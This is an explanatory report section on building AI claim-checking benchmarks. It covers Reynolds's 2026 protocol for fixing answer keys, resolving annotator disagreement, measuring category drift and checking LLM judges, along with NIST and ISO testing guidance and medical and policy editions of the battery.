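Correcting the answer key can tempt people to change answers until a favoured system does well. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes rules that make this harder. His benchmark tests, among other things, whether models can tell an instruction from a quotation. One pair of prompts tests an exception by telling the model not to print "BLUE" unless the next sentence asks for it. The next sentence asks for BLUE in one prompt and GREEN in the other.

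Reynolds fixes the expected response to each item before anyone sees a model's output. In one item, a model receives two conflicting instructions about colours and is then told to follow "the previous instruction". The expected response is to point out the ambiguity, but two of the three models he tested chose BLUE and the third chose GREEN. Reynolds concluded that the expected response might be wrong, but he left it unchanged and referred the item to reviewers who would not see the models' responses.

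When annotators disagree, they first record their own labels without trying to reach a consensus. An adjudicator then decides where the disagreement comes from. For the deposit rule, the four possible sources might look like this:

| Source of the disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in applying the rules | An annotator uses "contradicted" for a claim about State B, which the source doesn't mention. | Clarify the instructions |
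| Different information | Only one annotator has seen the 2025 amendment. | Give both the same source |
| Fault in the item | "Within a month" may or may not mean 30 days. | Reword or remove the item |
| Conflict over a category | After the exception is deleted from a rule that begins with "generally", one annotator calls the edit an exception drop and the other an omission. | Settle the definition, or mark the item as ambiguous |

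Reynolds also measures how many unchanged items move to a different category after a revision meant to keep the categories the same. If 20 out of 400 altered claims move from exception drops to omissions, the drift is 5 per cent, and the tester has to recalculate the old scores for both alterations.

The protocol separates judgements that a single pass or fail would combine, such as whether a response completes the task and whether it follows the policy. Its pilot shows the danger of merging categories. One LLM judge agreed with Reynolds on task success in 78 per cent of 54 responses, but it never used the label "partial success", which applied to 11 of them. Always answering "success" would have scored 67 per cent. A judge in the battery could look accurate while never using "not established" or never flagging an omission. Whenever the judge changes, the tester should compare how often the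 old and new versions use each verdict.

The pilot is too small to show that the protocol produces better answer keys. It had only 18 items, and Reynolds wrote the items, set the expected responses and labelled the outputs himself. He planned an independent review, but it had not taken place by July 2026.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance supports most of the conditions for comparability but does not appear to define the four alterations. The International Network's document comes closest to a manual for running the battery. It recommends that testers record versions and settings, keep full logs, report uncertainty and compare automated scoring with human judgements. However, it covers the use of existing tests and explicitly excludes building new ones, so it has no rules for writing altered claims.

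It builds on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft came out on 30 January 2026 and was open for comments until 31 March. The International Network still cited the draft in July. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that the draft also warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark measures.

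The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI is broader. Part 2, published in November 2025 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to decide how to test it. A draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2026) covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. Other parts cover red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and generative systems that respond to prompts. The published descriptions concern general methods rather than particular edits such as dropping an exception.

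An organisation can therefore follow all this guidance and still define an exception drop differently from others, so the definitions have to come from the battery itself.

### Legal, medical and policy editions

The four alterations also suit claims about medicine and public policy:

| Alteration | Medical example | Policy example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation flip | Denying that a guideline recommends a drug | Denying that claimants must report their savings |
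| Scope flip | Another country's guideline, or an earlier edition | Another region's scheme, or an earlier year |
| Exception drop | Deleting "unless the patient is pregnant" | Deleting "unless the claimant is a full-time student" |
| Omission | Leaving out one of the listed side effects | Leaving out one of the groups that qualify |

All editions need the same definitions, verdicts, control edits and scoring formulas to remain the same battery, but each can have its own sources, reviewers and weights for harm. Some old distinctions also need new examples. For instance, the difference between "need not" and "must not" also separates "the guideline does not recommend the drug" from "the guideline recommends against the drug".

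A medical tester may also want to change the patient group, for example from adults to children. This resembles a scope flip, but the battery defines scope as place and time. If the medical edition counted these edits in its scope score, that score would not be comparable with the legal edition's. The medical edition can instead include them as a fifth alteration with its own score.

A checker that scores 80 per cent on the legal edition and 70 per cent on the medical one isn't necessarily better at law, even if both editions use identical definitions, because the medical items may be harder. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, similarly gives organisations a common four-stage method for building their own tests. A shared method makes it easier to understand how someone obtained a score, but it doesn't put scores from different tests on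 the same scale.

Claims about invented rules, such as those of State A, could partly link checkers' results across editions. These claims require no legal or medical knowledge, and every edition could include the same set. If a checker does equally well on them in two editions but worse on the real medical claims in the later one, the test conditions probably didn't cause the drop. The tester can then look for the cause in the medical claims or in how the checker handles them.
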